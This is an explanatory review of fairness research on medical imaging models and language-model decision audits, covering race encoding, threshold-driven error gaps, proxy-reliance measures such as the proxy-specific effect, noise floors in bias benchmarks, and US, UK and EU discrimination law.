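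Yang and colleagues also tested their models on images from other hospitals. Accuracy at the original Boston hospital was a good predictor of accuracy elsewhere, but fairness there did not reliably predict fairness elsewhere. For effusion, the correlation between the age gaps at the original hospital and elsewhere was 0.98. For pneumothorax, the correlation for gaps between groups defined by both sex and race was −0.50, so models with smaller gaps at the original hospital tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. The correlation was negative for five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute.

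They then asked how a developer with data from only one hospital should choose a model. On average, choosing the model that encoded the least about an attribute led to smaller gaps at new hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. This is the best evidence that reducing encoding is useful in practice, but it mostly concerns age and sex. Only one of the five outside datasets records race, so race appears in eight of the 42 comparisons, four of them in combination with sex.

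### Why removing all encoding does not guarantee fairness

Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) argue in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* that removing race from a representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness.

A medical image model that encodes race does not necessarily make unequal errors. A perfect model makes no errors for anyone, but if disease rates differ by race, its predictions carry information about race, and so does its representation.

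It is not sufficient because a model whose representation contains no information about race must flag the same share of each group (demographic parity), even when the condition is more common in one group. In the MIMIC-CXR data that Glocker and colleagues used, 27% of X-rays from white patients and 16% of those from Black patients showed effusion. If a model flags 20% of each group, it must miss at least 7 of every 27 X-rays from white patients that show effusion and wrongly flag at least 4 of every 84 from Black patients that don't. Whatever share the model flags, the two groups' overall error rates must add up to at least 11 percentage points, the difference in how common effusion is.

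A developer could instead require the representation to be independent of race only among patients with the same diagnosis. This equalizes error rates, but it also forces sick patients in both groups to have the same distribution of risk scores. If one group's patients tend to have more advanced disease, the model has to score them like the milder cases in the other group. The scores also cannot be well calibrated in both groups, except in special cases.

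The argument seems right about complete removal, and it means that detectable encoding alone should not be treated as a fairness violation. It does not contradict Yang and colleagues' results, which concern how much a model encodes. Petersen and colleagues accept that methods to discourage unnecessarily strong encoding may help.

### How one threshold produces unequal errors

A model can be equally good at distinguishing sick from healthy patients in two groups and still have different error rates in each. Suppose a model gives each X-ray a score and flags those that score 1 or higher. The scores follow a bell curve around each average below, with a standard deviation of 1. In each row, group B's average is half a point higher than group A's.

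| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score without the disease | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average score with the disease | 1.5 | 2 |
| AUC within the group | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| False positive rate | 16% | 31% |
| False negative rate | 31% | 16% |

Adding half a point to every score in a group does not change the order of its patients, so the group's AUC stays the same. But more of its patients then score above the threshold, which causes more false alarms and fewer missed cases. Raising group B's threshold to 1.5 would make both error rates equal across the groups.

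Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) found in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* that this pattern is widespread. Each of their models combined an encoder, which turns an image into a representation, with a logistic regression that detects one of 13 findings, such as pneumonia. Each model had a single threshold, chosen to catch 80% of positive X-rays in a validation set. They tested 117 models based on nine public encoders and another 299 based on 22 encoders they trained themselves and one with random weights.

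The table gives results for the Boston hospital's images and for CheXpert, a similar collection from Stanford. Each difference is between the racial groups with the highest and lowest values.

| | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Significant differences in AUC, 299 models | 0 | 0 |
| Significant differences in false positive rate, 299 models | 259 | 140 |
| Significant differences in AUC, 117 models | 0 | 0 |
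| Significant differences in false positive rate, 117 models | 107 | 54 |
| Median difference in false positive rate, 117 models | 12 points | 6 points |
| Median difference in AUC, 117 models | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Median AUC difference expected by chance | 0.046 | 0.033 |

The statistical test accounted for many patients having several X-rays. When Lotfinia and colleagues randomly reassigned race among patients, a test that treated every image as independent found a difference in false positive rates 52% of the time, while their own test found one 5% of the time, as it should.

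The AUCs could still differ even though the study found no significant differences. In Boston, a difference typically had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant, even before correcting for multiple tests, so the study could have missed moderate differences. The evidence for equal AUCs is better at Stanford, where the typical difference was almost exactly the size expected by chance.

Patients under 40 in Boston illustrate the shift in scores. For Hispanic patients, the models had a median false positive rate of 13% and detected a median of 50% of findings. For white patients, the figures were 28% and 70%. If the scores follow bell curves, the AUC is just under 0.8 for both groups. The models therefore seem about equally able to recognize disease in both, but the shared threshold is effectively stricter for Hispanic patients.

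If shifted scores are the general explanation, the group with the fewest false alarms should also tend to have the most missed findings. In Boston, the same group had both in 60 of the 117 models, compared with about 29 expected by chance. The evidence from Stanford is weaker, with 48 models compared with about 39 expected by chance. Black patients usually had the fewest false alarms at Stanford, and they had the most missed findings in 69 models. However, no racial difference in the share of findings detected was statistically significant at either hospital.

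The choice of encoder made little difference to the gap in false positive rates within hospitals. The median gap was 9.6 points for encoders trained on equal numbers of images from each racial group, and 9.3 points for the encoder with random weights. A complete model can therefore have such gaps even if its encoder has learned nothing about race.

These results do not show why one group's scores are higher. The group may have more disease or more risk factors, and different base rates alone can produce error gaps. But a model that detected race and added half a point to every score in group B would produce the same table as the example above, so equal AUCs do not rule out heavy reliance on race.

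Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals examine their thresholds before retraining a model, although they did not test new thresholds. Setting a separate threshold for each racial group would use race directly. They cite a less controversial option from Lotter, who had reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis by setting separate thresholds for X-rays taken from the front and from the back.

### What happens when researchers remove race

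The most direct way to test whether a model uses encoded race is to remove race from the representation and see what changes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, did this with six pretrained image models and 230,697 X-rays from the Boston hospital. For each of 24 patient characteristics, they subtracted the part of the representation that a linear regression predicted from that characteristic, retrained the final layer, and measured how much the AUC for detecting disease fell.

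| Characteristic | AUC of the probe | Fall in diagnostic AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was harder to predict from the representation than race, but removing heart failure had 12 times the effect of removing race. How well a probe could detect a characteristic was a poor guide to how much the final layer depended on it. The strength of the characteristic's association with the disease was a much better guide, explaining about half of the variation in that dependence. This makes sense because training gives weight to whatever helps predict the target.

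Kim and colleagues also measured differences in diagnostic AUC between four racial groups. Removing race changed the average difference only from 0.071 to 0.070. They conclude that the difference does not come from a direct, linear use of race.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. For race, their method amounts to subtracting each racial group's average representation, m, from the representation x of every member. If the final layer has weights w, the score changes from w·x to w·x − w·m. Every score in the group shifts by the same amount, so the ranking within the group stays the same, and the within-group AUC can change only because of the retraining. The method could therefore remove a large racial shift in scores without affecting the measure that Kim and colleagues used to look for it.

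The small fall in overall AUC is not conclusive either. In the example with groups A and B, if the groups are the same size and have the same disease rate, removing the half-point shift eliminates a 15-point gap in false positive rates but raises the overall AUC only from 0.848 to 0.856. The altered representation also still contained information about race, because a small neural network could predict race from it with an AUC of 0.91.

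In *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure* (November 2026), Askari and Golnari measured error rates instead. They used LEACE, a method that changes a representation as little as possible while giving every group the same average. No linear classifier can then recover the group from the data used to fit the method. They erased age, sex and race together from the representations that two encoders, BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO, produced from Stanford X-rays, then trained small neural networks on the altered representations.

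The table shows underdiagnosis gaps, in percentage points, before and after erasure. A positive number means the models wrongly classified sick patients as healthy more often in the first group than in the comparison group.

| Groups compared | BiomedCLIP, before / after | RAD-DINO, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 and 60 to 80 | 16.7 / 5.4 | 13.6 / 10.1 |
| 40 to 60 and 60 to 80 | 8.6 / 3.5 | 6.9 / 5.1 |
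| Black and white | 9.5 / 4.4 | 10.6 / 9.6 |

The gaps for younger patients shrank with both encoders, and diagnostic AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.02. But Kim and colleagues found no reduction in age gaps after removing age and two heart conditions. The two results are compatible because Kim and colleagues measured AUC, while Askari and Golnari measured errors at a threshold. Erasure can shift a group's scores relative to the threshold without changing how well the model ranks patients within the group.

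The results for race are less clear. The Black–white gap halved with BiomedCLIP, but the confidence interval for the change included zero, and with RAD-DINO the gap hardly changed. After erasure, a small neural network could still predict race from RAD-DINO with an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.59 from BiomedCLIP. The diagnostic networks may have continued to use the remaining information about race, but a comparison of two encoders is not enough to establish this.

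Even the reduction in the racial gap with BiomedCLIP might have come from erasing age rather than race. Black patients in the Stanford data are five to eight years younger on average than white and Asian patients, according to Glocker and colleagues, and the models underdiagnosed younger patients more often. An experiment that erased only race would help to separate the two effects.

Sutariya and Petersen tried to reduce encoding by altering the X-rays before training. They trained models on Boston images and tested them on Stanford ones, with these results:

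| Alteration | AUC for race | AUC for disease | Average racial difference in AUC for disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Crop to a box around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Black out everything except the lungs and a margin | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Adjust the contrast | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

They recommend cropping, which reduced both the encoding of race and the racial difference with little loss of accuracy, though it reduced neither on Boston images. But encoding does not seem to explain why the four methods affected the racial difference differently. Blacking out the surroundings reduced encoding the most but left the racial difference as large as before, while adjusting the contrast reduced the difference without reducing encoding.

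## How much reliance on group-linked information is justified in language models?

Removing race-linked information from a model shows how much the model relied on it, but not how much reliance was warranted. Suppose a language model helps a hospital decide which of two patients to treat first, and its choice changes when someone edits a patient's neighborhood and occupation. Both are associated with race, so the change could be discrimination. It could also be a sound inference, since people who work in dusty places may well have worse lungs.

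Economists have the same difficulty when they study human decisions. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) distinguish three causes of discrimination: dislike of a group, accurate beliefs about it, and inaccurate beliefs about it. They show that discrimination caused by inaccurate beliefs can look like either of the other two kinds, and that fewer than 7% of the economics papers they reviewed considered inaccurate beliefs.

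Many audits of language models record only whether the answer changes. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds one non-clinical fact at a time to a patient's description and checks whether the urgency rating changes. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, tested 32 proxies, each in a positive and a negative wording, and found that models tended to change a patient's perceived severity with either wording. This suggests that the models responded more to the proxy's topic than to whether the wording was positive or negative.

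In some tasks, it is an error for group-linked information to change a model's answer at all. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, had 18 models grade call-center workers on questions such as whether they greeted the customer. A worker's name has no bearing on that, but altering details such as the name reversed between 5.4% and 13.0% of the judgments, depending on the model. In other tasks, the right answer depends on the group. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, give the example of the US military draft, which applies only to men. Triage and lending are harder because some reliance on a proxy may be justified, and the auditor has to work out how much.

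### Comparing reliance with the evidence

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, measured this with simulated patients, so they knew exactly what each field predicted. In the main version, twelve numbers with clinical-sounding names describe each patient. Eight are task fields, which always affect the patient's true risk. The other four are proxies, whose values tend to be higher in one of two hidden groups. The prompt never mentions the group, and the group has no effect of its own on risk. Wu and Xiao set how much the proxies add to risk, starting from zero.

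The audit works as follows:

1. Show the model 80 patients with their risk scores, then two new patients, and ask which one to prioritize. One of the two is the target.
2. Replace the target's proxy values with the values that patient would have as a member of group 1, and then with those for group 0. Leave the task fields and the other patient unchanged.
3. Ask about each version twice, with the patients in both orders.
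4. Repeat for 99 pairs and calculate the proxy-specific effect (PSE):

PSE = P(target chosen | group 1 values) − P(target chosen | group 0 values)

If the model chooses the target in 70% of the prompts with group 1 values and 50% of those with group 0 values, the PSE is 20 percentage points.

Asking in both orders matters because models often favor the candidate listed first. In a hiring test from *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a preference score of +0.68 when the candidate from the marginalized group came second and −0.91 when that candidate came first. The average, about −0.11, is a slight preference for the marginalized candidate. Half the difference between the two scores, 0.80, is the preference for the first candidate, which an audit using only one order would have mistaken for prejudice.

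Wu and Xiao compare the PSE with two reference values calculated from the same replacements. One comes from the true rule that generated the risk scores, and the other from a Bayesian linear regression fitted to the same 80 examples the model saw. A model over-relies on the proxies if its PSE is reliably above the reference and under-relies on them if it is reliably below. The regression is the fairer comparison because the true rule contains information that nobody could extract from 80 patients.

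### Nearly the same reliance at every level

The table shows the PSE of the two references and four models as the proxies become more predictive. At the strongest level, the proxies account for about a third of the variation in true risk.

| What the proxies add to risk | True rule | Regression | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.7-max | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 21 | 24 | 25 | 29 |
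| A little | 6 | 4 | 21 | 22 | 28 | 32 |
| More | 17 | 13 | 26 | 25 | 28 | 32 |
| Most | 27 | 23 | 24 | 21 | 30 | 32 |

When the proxies were useless, replacing them still moved the models' choices by 21 to 29 points. As the regression's reliance rose from 0 to 23 points, the models' reliance barely changed. Wu and Xiao measure this with the slope of a line relating each model's PSE to the regression's. A slope of 1 means that the model adjusts as much as the regression. The average slope across Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen and two sets of field names was 0.05, with a 90% interval from −0.04 to 0.13. GPT's slope was 0.28 in a repeat measurement, still far below 1.

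DeepSeek's output shifted by 24 points when the evidence supported no shift, and by 21 points when it supported 23. An audit that recorded only the size of the shift would treat these results as nearly identical, though the first shift was entirely unjustified and the second was about right. The second result seems to be accidental, since a model that always shifts by about 20 points will be about right when the evidence happens to support a shift of that size.

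A model would produce this pattern if it ignored the risk scores, added up the twelve numbers and chose the patient with the higher total. Its PSE would be exactly the same in every row, because Wu and Xiao used the same pairs and replacements throughout. The models' accuracy is consistent with something like this. With useless proxies, they chose the wrong patient in 30% to 38% of pairs, compared with 2% for the regression. But when a six-field version of the prompt stated the scoring rule and its weights, Sonnet made almost no errors and its PSE was zero. The over-reliance therefore looks like a failure to learn the rule from examples rather than a fixed tendency to use the proxies.

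The models were also limited to replying with a patient number, and Sonnet and Qwen answered without a reasoning step. GPT did reason and handled useless proxies no better, but a model that could run code might fit the regression itself.

The over-reliance on useless proxies appeared again in all 16 tests that Wu and Xiao ran on two new simulated populations with DeepSeek and Qwen. The size of DeepSeek's effect is less certain. In the tests behind the table, its answer changed with the order of presentation for about 41% of the unaltered pairs. Among pairs where order made no difference under either set of proxy values, its PSE with useless proxies fell from 24 points to about 3. Wu and Xiao reply that this restriction selects the clearer decisions, where replacing the proxies is less likely to change the answer. That is reasonable, but it also means that much of DeepSeek's reliance came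 from close decisions.

### Labels and field names

If the models treat bigger numbers as signs of greater need, they should rely less on proxies that have no visible order. Wu and Xiao tested this by sorting each useless proxy into four equal-sized bins. They labeled the bins either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes, and used the same labels in the 80 examples.

| Model | PSE, ordered labels | PSE, arbitrary codes | Difference (95% interval) |
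|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 | 10.1 (3.0 to 17.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 (0.5 to 10.1) |
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 | 16.7 (5.6 to 27.8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 (−1.5 to 12.6) |

Both versions contain the same information, and the regression's PSE was −5 points in each. Every model relied more on the ordered labels than on the arbitrary codes, although the interval for DeepSeek includes zero. Order is only part of the explanation, because Qwen still relied on the arbitrary codes. Wu and Xiao recommend that auditors start with ordered fields that track group membership, such as income bands and neighborhood deprivation scores.

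Field names also affected reliance. With no examples in the prompt, Sonnet's reliance on useless proxies was 20 points when they had names such as "inflammation composite" and −1 when they had names such as "community health index". The same change lowered DeepSeek's reliance only from 22 points to 16. Part of the effect may come from caution about social information that the models learned in training, and part from how they read the names, since a high community health index sounds like good news but the prompt said that higher values meant greater severity. *Robustness is Important* (2025) reports similar sensitivity in ordinary data-fitting tasks, where models' predictions changed with variable names, column order and data format.

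The social names also produced under-reliance. When the proxies predicted risk and the true rule had a PSE of 10 points, Sonnet's PSE was 17 with the clinical names and −1 with the social ones. A model that avoids social information can therefore neglect patients whose circumstances put them at risk. But this comparison is harsh, because without examples Sonnet had no way to learn how much the proxies mattered.

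Adding the 80 examples raised Sonnet's reliance on the useless proxies with social names from −1 to 19 points. Wu and Xiao then altered the examples so that each proxy had a chosen correlation with the risk scores. With clinical names and a correlation of 0.4, Sonnet's PSE was 34 points and the regression's was 1. The regression weights a proxy by what it adds once the task fields are known, which here was almost nothing. Sonnet seems to have responded to the raw correlation instead, a common statistical mistake that is serious when the fields track race.

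### Hospital records

Wu and Xiao also tested Sonnet on real records of patients discharged from US hospitals between 1999 and 2008. The model had to choose which of two patients to call first. The correct answer depended on nine clinical fields, weighted by how well they predicted readmission within 30 days. The proxies, the patient's insurer and source of admission, had no weight. Wu and Xiao replaced them with values drawn from the distribution for patients of the other race (Black or white) with similar clinical fields.

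Across 1,200 pairs, the replacement changed Sonnet's choices by only 0.2 points, compared with 1.3 for the regression. But it altered the target's proxies in only 379 of those pairs and rarely changed the insurer, so this result is weak evidence about how Sonnet uses insurance.

A follow-up test changed every target's insurer from Blue Cross/Blue Shield to Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, and changed the true rule so that Medicaid predicted higher risk. The true rule's PSE was 10 points and Sonnet's was 40, so some response was justified, but Sonnet's was about four times as strong as the evidence supported. Wu and Xiao see the small effect in the main test as consistent with their explanation about ordered values. The Medicaid result fits that explanation less well, because insurers' names have no numerical order. The word "Medicaid" has associations with certain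 kinds of patients, and these may matter as much as any visible scale.

### Why ranking accuracy missed the errors

An auditor who checked only accuracy would have missed most of this. With useless proxies, social names and no examples, Sonnet and DeepSeek had similar error rates (30.8% and 30.3%), but Sonnet's PSE was −1 point and DeepSeek's was 16 points.

Accuracy can improve even while reliance stays wrong. Qwen's error rate fell from 38% to 23% as the proxies went from useless to strongly predictive, but most of that improvement did not come from learning. When Wu and Xiao scored Qwen's original choices against the new true ranking, the error rate was already about 12 points lower. Qwen had favored patients with high proxy values from the start, and the new rule made more of those patients the correct choice.

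Very high accuracy would limit over-reliance on useless proxies. Replacing a useless proxy never changes which patient is sicker, so if the replacement reverses a model's decision, the decision must be wrong in one of the two versions. A model that was right at least 98% of the time on both versions could have a PSE of at most 2 points. The four models were wrong far too often for this limit to help. The limit also no longer holds when the proxies are predictive, because replacing them can then change the right answer.

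### Telling a group effect from noise

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt. When Wu and Xiao sent GPT the same prompts twice, 12% of its choices changed. The PSE keeps the direction of each change, so random changes tend to cancel out. Measures that ignore direction count these random changes as disparity unless the auditor subtracts the noise.

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark *AgentFairBench* from 48 profiles of job candidates, loan applicants and patients that contain no demographic information. They gave each profile six names in turn, typical of white, Black and Hispanic men and women. The name should not matter, so the justified reliance on it is zero. They tested three Anthropic models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Some prompts asked for an immediate decision, while others asked for step-by-step reasoning,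 a simulated debate or a statement of whether more information was needed.

The benchmark has four main measures:

| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual flip rate | How often a profile's decision differs between a group's name and a reference name | Differences in score that do not change the decision |
| Mean absolute score difference | The gap between a profile's highest and lowest scores across the six names, averaged over profiles | Whether the same group tends to score lowest |
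| Action-rate disparity | The groups' rates of favorable decisions | Reversals that cancel out |
| Information-request disparity | How often the model asks for more information about each group | Unequal decisions after equal requests |

The flip rate is a gross measure, like the symmetric difference, and action-rate disparity is another name for the demographic parity gap. Morla and colleagues took the flip rate and score difference from Mayilvaghanan and colleagues, but they calculate the score difference as the range across all six versions instead of averaging the differences between pairs.

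The range needs its own noise floor, meaning the value it would have if names made no difference. An obvious choice is to run the same prompt twice and record the average difference. But six random scores are naturally more spread out than two. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected values are:

Range of six scores: 2.53σ

Difference between two scores: 1.13σ

The ratio is 2.25, so a model that ignored names would appear to have a disparity more than twice the size of its noise. In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues mistakenly read a ratio of 2.4 as evidence of substantial disparity. A similar problem affects the share of profiles whose decisions differ across the six names. If each decision is randomly favorable 10% of the time, two runs disagree 18% of the time, but six runs include at least one disagreement 47% of the time.

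Their solution is to run every prompt at least twice, estimate the noise for each profile, and simulate how large a range noise alone would produce across six scores. They then divide the observed range by the simulated one, which should give a ratio of about 1 if names have no effect.

A separate test looks for consistent differences between groups. It shuffles the group labels within each profile many times and checks whether the groups' average scores differ more in the real data than in the shuffled data. The test cannot use the range within each profile, because shuffling the labels leaves the highest and lowest scores unchanged.

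Morla and colleagues tested 34 combinations of model, task and prompt, and the two methods picked out different ones. The table lists every combination in which either the ratio was reliably above 1 or the shuffling test was significant after correction for multiple tests. The ratio criterion excludes cases with almost no noise to divide by.

| Model, task and prompt | Ratio to noise (95% interval) | p-value of shuffling test |
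|---|---|---|
| Llama, hiring, reasoning | 1.89 (1.46 to 3.17) | 0.667 |
| Llama, lending, information request | 2.40 (1.22 to 13.83) | 1.000 |
| Sonnet, hiring, immediate decision | 0.97 (0.86 to 1.09) | 0.003 |
| Llama, hiring, immediate decision | 0.79 (0.70 to 0.88) | 0.005 |
| Fable, hiring, simulated debate | 0.99 (0.88 to 1.15) | 0.011 |
| Sonnet, hiring, simulated debate | 0.90 (0.77 to 1.12) | 0.042 |

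In the top two rows, names changed the scores by more than noise would, but no group consistently did better or worse. In the other four, white men scored slightly lower, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100, and so regularly that chance is an unlikely explanation. The effect was too small to widen the overall range. In Sonnet's immediate hiring decisions, the gap also affected who advanced, with rates of 50% for white men and 65% for Black women. Requests for more information did not differ significantly between groups.

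The noise floor may be too high. In eleven combinations, the whole interval for the ratio was below 1, which should be rare if the floor is right, because a group effect can only increase the expected range. The ratio may therefore miss some real effects, possibly including one in Llama's immediate hiring decisions, which had a ratio of 0.79 but a clear result on the shuffling test.

The finding about white men needs replication. It comes from 24 hiring profiles and five names per group, and Morla and colleagues picked out the lowest of six groups after seeing the results. The names also signal social status as well as race. Human raters associated the names of Black people with lower status 56% of the time and never did so for the names of white people.

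### When the right amount is still in dispute

Wu and Xiao's references depend on choices another analyst could make differently. They built into the regression both the noise level of the scores and the fact that risk is a weighted sum of the fields, which the language models had to infer. A weaker learner would have set a less demanding standard. Even this regression sometimes relied on useless proxies, with a PSE of −5 points when there were 18 fields. The simulation is also much tidier than real triage, where nobody knows the true rule.

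A second difficulty is deciding whether a proxy's predictive value should count as evidence when it comes from revealing the group. This never happens in the simulation, because the hidden group does not affect risk, but it may happen in real data. In the Northside insurance example, a regression without race would support the full price of $132, including the $20 that comes from guessing a customer's race. A model that matched this regression would have no excess reliance by Wu and Xiao's standard, but it would still discriminate by proxy as Lindholm and colleagues define it. An auditor with data on race could instead use the averaged-out price of $112 as the reference.

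Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, judge reliance by the kind of information involved, not its amount. They generated 60,884 résumés from US population statistics and had eight models score them. They then divided the effect of gender or race on the scores into three parts: one that runs through education and experience, which they treat as legitimate; one that runs through name and address, which they do not; and a direct effect that runs through neither. In 6 of 120 tests, the direct and indirect effects canceled out, so the total effect was close to zero.

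The direct effect was significant in 49 of the 80 tests where the résumé did not state or show the person's race or gender. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that models infer and use the trait. But a model can infer gender only from something in the résumé, such as the first name, and an effect through the name should count toward the name-and-address part. Their method groups variables with many values into broader categories, which may have left some of the names' effect in the direct part.

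This division depends on a judgment about which features are acceptable, as do the exemptions that Yeom and colleagues allow in linear models. Yu and colleagues say that the judgment can vary between jurisdictions and jobs. The division also doesn't limit how much a model may rely on an acceptable feature. A model that gave a degree five times the weight it deserved could still be classed as using a legitimate qualification, though Wu and Xiao's audit would detect the excess.

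Neither method can correct a biased outcome. If biased policing has distorted arrest records, a regression fitted to them may support relying on proxies for race. Wu and Xiao do not claim otherwise, and they leave whether a use is fair or lawful to the rules of the setting where the decision is made.

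## Which measure do law and lending practice call for, and what if race is not recorded?

US, UK and EU law each recognize two kinds of discrimination claim. One is about the reason for a decision, so reliance measures are relevant to it. The other is about unequal results, which disparity metrics describe.

### Two kinds of claim

In US law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of race, either openly or through a stand-in chosen for its link with race. Disparate impact occurs when a policy that looks neutral gives one group substantially worse results. The Supreme Court recognized this second kind of claim in an employment case, *Griggs v. Duke Power*, in 1971. A disparate-impact case has three steps:

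1. The claimant identifies a policy and shows that one group receives a benefit at a substantially lower rate.
2. The employer or lender can defend the policy by showing that it serves a legitimate business need.
3. The claimant can still win by showing that another policy would meet the same need with less disparity.

The first step compares outcomes, so the closest measure is the demographic parity gap. Lenders often use the same two approval rates to calculate an "adverse impact ratio" instead, dividing one group's rate by the other's. The choice matters when approvals are rare. Approval rates of 60% and 80% have a ratio of 0.75 and a gap of 20 percentage points, while rates of 3% and 4% have the same ratio but a gap of one point. Error-rate gaps have no set role in this test.

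UK and EU law distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. These resemble the US categories, but direct discrimination doesn't require intent and generally can't be justified, even if it makes predictions more accurate. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against using gender to set insurance prices, although gender helps predict claims.

US constitutional law is much more demanding about intent. Massachusetts once gave veterans a lifetime preference for state jobs, when about 98% of veterans were men. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld the preference because the legislature had not adopted it to exclude women. By that standard, a high reliance score would not prove discrimination, even if the proxy closely tracked race.

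| Claim | What the claimant must show | Can the defendant justify it? | Most relevant measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment (US) | The decision was based on race, or on a proxy chosen because of race | Rarely | Reliance, as evidence to support a claim of intent |
| Disparate impact (US) | A neutral policy gives groups substantially different results | Yes, by business need | Demographic parity gap or ratio |
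| Direct discrimination (UK and EU) | Less favorable treatment because of race or something inextricably linked to it | Generally no | Proxy capacity and proxy use |
| Indirect discrimination (UK and EU) | A neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage | Yes, if the rule is proportionate | Disparity metrics |

### US rules in late 2026

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority (Executive Order 14281). In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It also proposed narrowing the ban on discouraging applicants and restricting special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. By August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB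 and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the CFPB's final rule, which eliminates or narrows three protections in Regulation B, according to Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from one of the groups representing them. It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

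The executive order did not repeal any statute. Congress has written disparate impact into employment law, and in 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. Private claimants can still sue under both laws. For other loans, disparate impact claims have depended much more on Regulation B, so the CFPB's change matters most for those loans.

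States can also set their own rules. New Jersey has adopted a disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

Federal agencies are less interested in unequal results than they were, but they still treat the deliberate use of proxies as discrimination. In a July 2025 memo, the Attorney General warned recipients of federal funds that neutral criteria that work as proxies are illegal if the recipient uses them intending to help or harm people because of a protected trait. The memo gave "lived experience" and geographic targeting as examples.

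Xin and colleagues describe two state approaches in insurance. A 2021 Colorado law prohibits unfair discrimination through outside consumer data and the models that use it. The state regulator's 2023 draft rule for life insurers combines the two families of measures. An insurer would first estimate each applicant's race and test whether approvals or premiums differ by race, after adjusting for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use. If a difference was statistically significant and above a set size, the insurer would run a second test to find which inputs contribute to it.

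In June 2024 a life insurers' trade group proposed an alternative that also adjusts for the model's output, which would make the test much weaker. If premiums depended only on the model's score, people with the same score would pay the same premium, and the test would show no racial difference even if the model was redlining.

New York's July 2024 guidance lets insurers choose the method. It encourages them to check for disproportionate effects and allows them to infer race by accepted statistical methods, but they are not expected to collect data on race for this purpose.

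### Choosing the model with the least proxy power

Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, proposes that courts compare models by "total proxy power". If two models predict repayment equally well, the lender should use the one that depends less on proxies for race. Lawmakers could later add a cap on proxy power for models that differ slightly in accuracy. Fagan would leave claimants to find the better model, provided they can get the data to test it.

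The proposal assumes that alternatives exist, and Fagan cites one. In a study of about 250,000 purchases from a German shopping website, simple facts about customers' devices and email addresses predicted default better than a credit score did. Customers who ordered on a phone defaulted 2.14% of the time, compared with 0.74% for those on a desktop computer. In Fagan's hypothetical, this kind of model has a proxy power of 0.05 for race and an equally accurate credit-score model has one of 0.08, so the lender should choose the first.

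Fagan suggests two ways to calculate proxy power. One multiplies each feature's correlation with race by its importance to the prediction, then adds up the results. The other uses R², the share of the variation in repayment that a model explains. If a model's features explain 65% and adding race raises this to 70%, the proxy power is 5%.

The R² method can rank models backwards, because a perfect proxy leaves race with nothing to add. Suppose income explains 60% of the variation in repayment and race explains another 5%, and the two are unrelated. Two lenders each add one feature to income:

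| Added feature | R² without race | R² with race | Proxy power by the R² method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job history, unrelated to race or income, which explains 5% | 65% | 70% | 5% |
| A zip code measure that matches race exactly | 65% | 65% | 0% |

The models are equally accurate, but the test rates the one with a perfect proxy for race as better. Fagan warns that the R² method doesn't suit every context, but this failure occurs in the case the test is designed to detect. The multiplication method ranks these two models correctly, but it can miss proxies that combine several features.

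A more basic objection is that the law calls for an alternative with less disparate results, and reducing proxy power doesn't guarantee one. In one insurance example from Lindholm and colleagues, a race-blind model inferred group membership and charged everyone the same price. Removing the inference created a price gap between the groups. A claimant would still need a disparity metric to show that the alternative was less discriminatory.

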